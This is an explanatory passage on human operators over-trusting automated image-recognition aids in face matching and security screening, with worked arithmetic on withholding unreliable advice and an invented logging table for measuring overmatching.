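With only 20 people in each group, such a small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. On hard pairs, the notice had no clear effect on accuracy. Knowing that a machine is new is little help to people who can't tell whether it is right. When the machine improved, the notice did no visible harm, but in actual use frequent notices might make people distrust a good update or stop reading the notices. If the new machine's accuracy had been measured, including that figure would make the notice more useful.

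### Answering before seeing the aid

Recording an answer before the aid's output appears forces operators to look for themselves. It also shows whether the aid changed their minds. But it takes extra time, and operators may cling to a wrong first answer when a good aid disagrees.

All of the participants who received advice in the face matching experiment answered before seeing it, as did everyone in the noisy-picture study by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so neither can show whether answering first reduces overmatching. But answering first isn't a complete remedy. On hard pairs in the face matching experiment, these participants still lost 16 percentage points of accuracy when the machine was nearly always wrong.

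### Handling poor images

The case for the next three measures is based on arithmetic and on how people behaved in related experiments, not on trials of the measures themselves.

The simplest way to keep agreement in line with accuracy is to measure the aid's accuracy separately at each level of image quality. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did this for their three classifiers at eight levels of noise, and also measured people's accuracy at each level before and after advice. An organisation that uses an aid needs similar figures for its own images.

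It could then withhold the aid's output below some level of quality, or mark it as less reliable. Consider again the aid whose "target" messages are right 84% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on poor images, and an operator with a d' of 1 on those images. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the choices compare as follows:

| What the operator sees on a poor image | Operator's accuracy |
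|---|---|
| The message, with the overall figure of 84% | 64% |
| No message | 69% |
| The message, with the correct figure of 60% | 71% |

The first and third rows assume the operator makes ideal use of the figure, and the second row assumes the operator favours neither answer. Giving the message with the correct figure is best, and withholding the message is better than giving it with the wrong figure. In practice, an operator who uses the correct figure badly could easily lose its two-point advantage over no message.

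The threshold for withholding advice should depend on how well the aid performs, not on how bad the image looks to a person. In the face matching experiment, people were unsure about the hard pairs but the good machine was right on 95% of them, so withholding its advice would have removed the best evidence available. An aid that withholds a message should display something like "image too poor to assess", because operators may otherwise take silence to mean there is no target.

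The third measure is to get a better image, perhaps by scanning a bag again or taking another frame from a video. This helps the operator and may help the aid too. If the aid's message is right 75% of the time, raising the operator's d' from 1 to 2 raises the best possible accuracy from 78% to 87%. That prevents nine errors in every 100 cases, so new images are worth getting if preventing one error justifies obtaining about 11 of them. Often no better image exists, as with security footage of a theft, and then only other evidence can help.

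### How to measure the problem

An organisation can find out whether its operators overmatch by logging, for every case, the operator's first and final answers, the aid's output, the image quality and, once known, the truth. The noisy-picture study collected all five. The results should separate cases where the aid was right from cases where it was wrong within each band of image quality.

Here is an invented example, in which each case has two possible answers:

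| Image quality | Aid's output | Cases | Operator agreed at first | Operator agreed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Correct | 360 | 306 (85%) | 342 (95%) |
| Clear | Wrong | 40 | 6 (15%) | 10 (25%) |
| Poor | Correct | 120 | 84 (70%) | 102 (85%) |
| Poor | Wrong | 80 | 32 (40%) | 60 (75%) |

On clear images, the operators' final answers agree with the aid in 352 (342 + 10) of 400 cases, or 88%, slightly below the aid's accuracy of 90%. On poor images, they agree 81% of the time although the aid is right only 60% of the time, so they overmatch by 21 points.

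On clear images, the operators' first answers were right in 340 cases (the 306 correct outputs they agreed with and the 34 wrong ones they disagreed with), and their final answers were right in 372. Their accuracy rose from 85% to 93%, which is better than the aid's. On poor images, the number of right answers fell from 132 to 122, or from 66% to 61%. Overmatching was a mistake there, because the operators would have done better to keep their first answers.

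When operators initially disagreed with the aid, they were better at choosing when to switch to its answer on clear images than on poor ones. On poor images, the aid was right in 36 of 84 disagreements. Operators switched in 18 of those 36 cases and in 28 of the 48 where the aid was wrong, so they lost ten more right answers than they gained. On clear images, they switched in 36 of the 54 disagreements where the aid was right and in only 4 of the 34 where it was wrong.

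If the aid had been right in most of the disagreements on poor images, the operators' habit of deferring to it could have improved accuracy and made the overmatching worthwhile. Where misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, the log should count them separately and weight each by how harmful it is. It should also separate "target" outputs from "no target" ones.

Percentages from small logs are imprecise. The 75% in the last row, based on 80 wrong outputs, has a margin of error of about nine or ten points either way. The 25% for clear images, based on 40, has a margin of about 13. The margins are wider if a few operators supplied most of the cases. Operators' habits can differ widely, so the same table for each operator is also useful.

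The hardest thing to record is usually whether the aid was right. Police who reject a face recognition match may never learn whether it was correct, and a screener who passes a bag seldom finds out what was in it. If an organisation checks only the outputs that operators accept, it will find the false alarms they accepted but not the correct outputs they rejected. It therefore also needs to investigate a random sample of rejected outputs, or add test cases whose answers it already knows.
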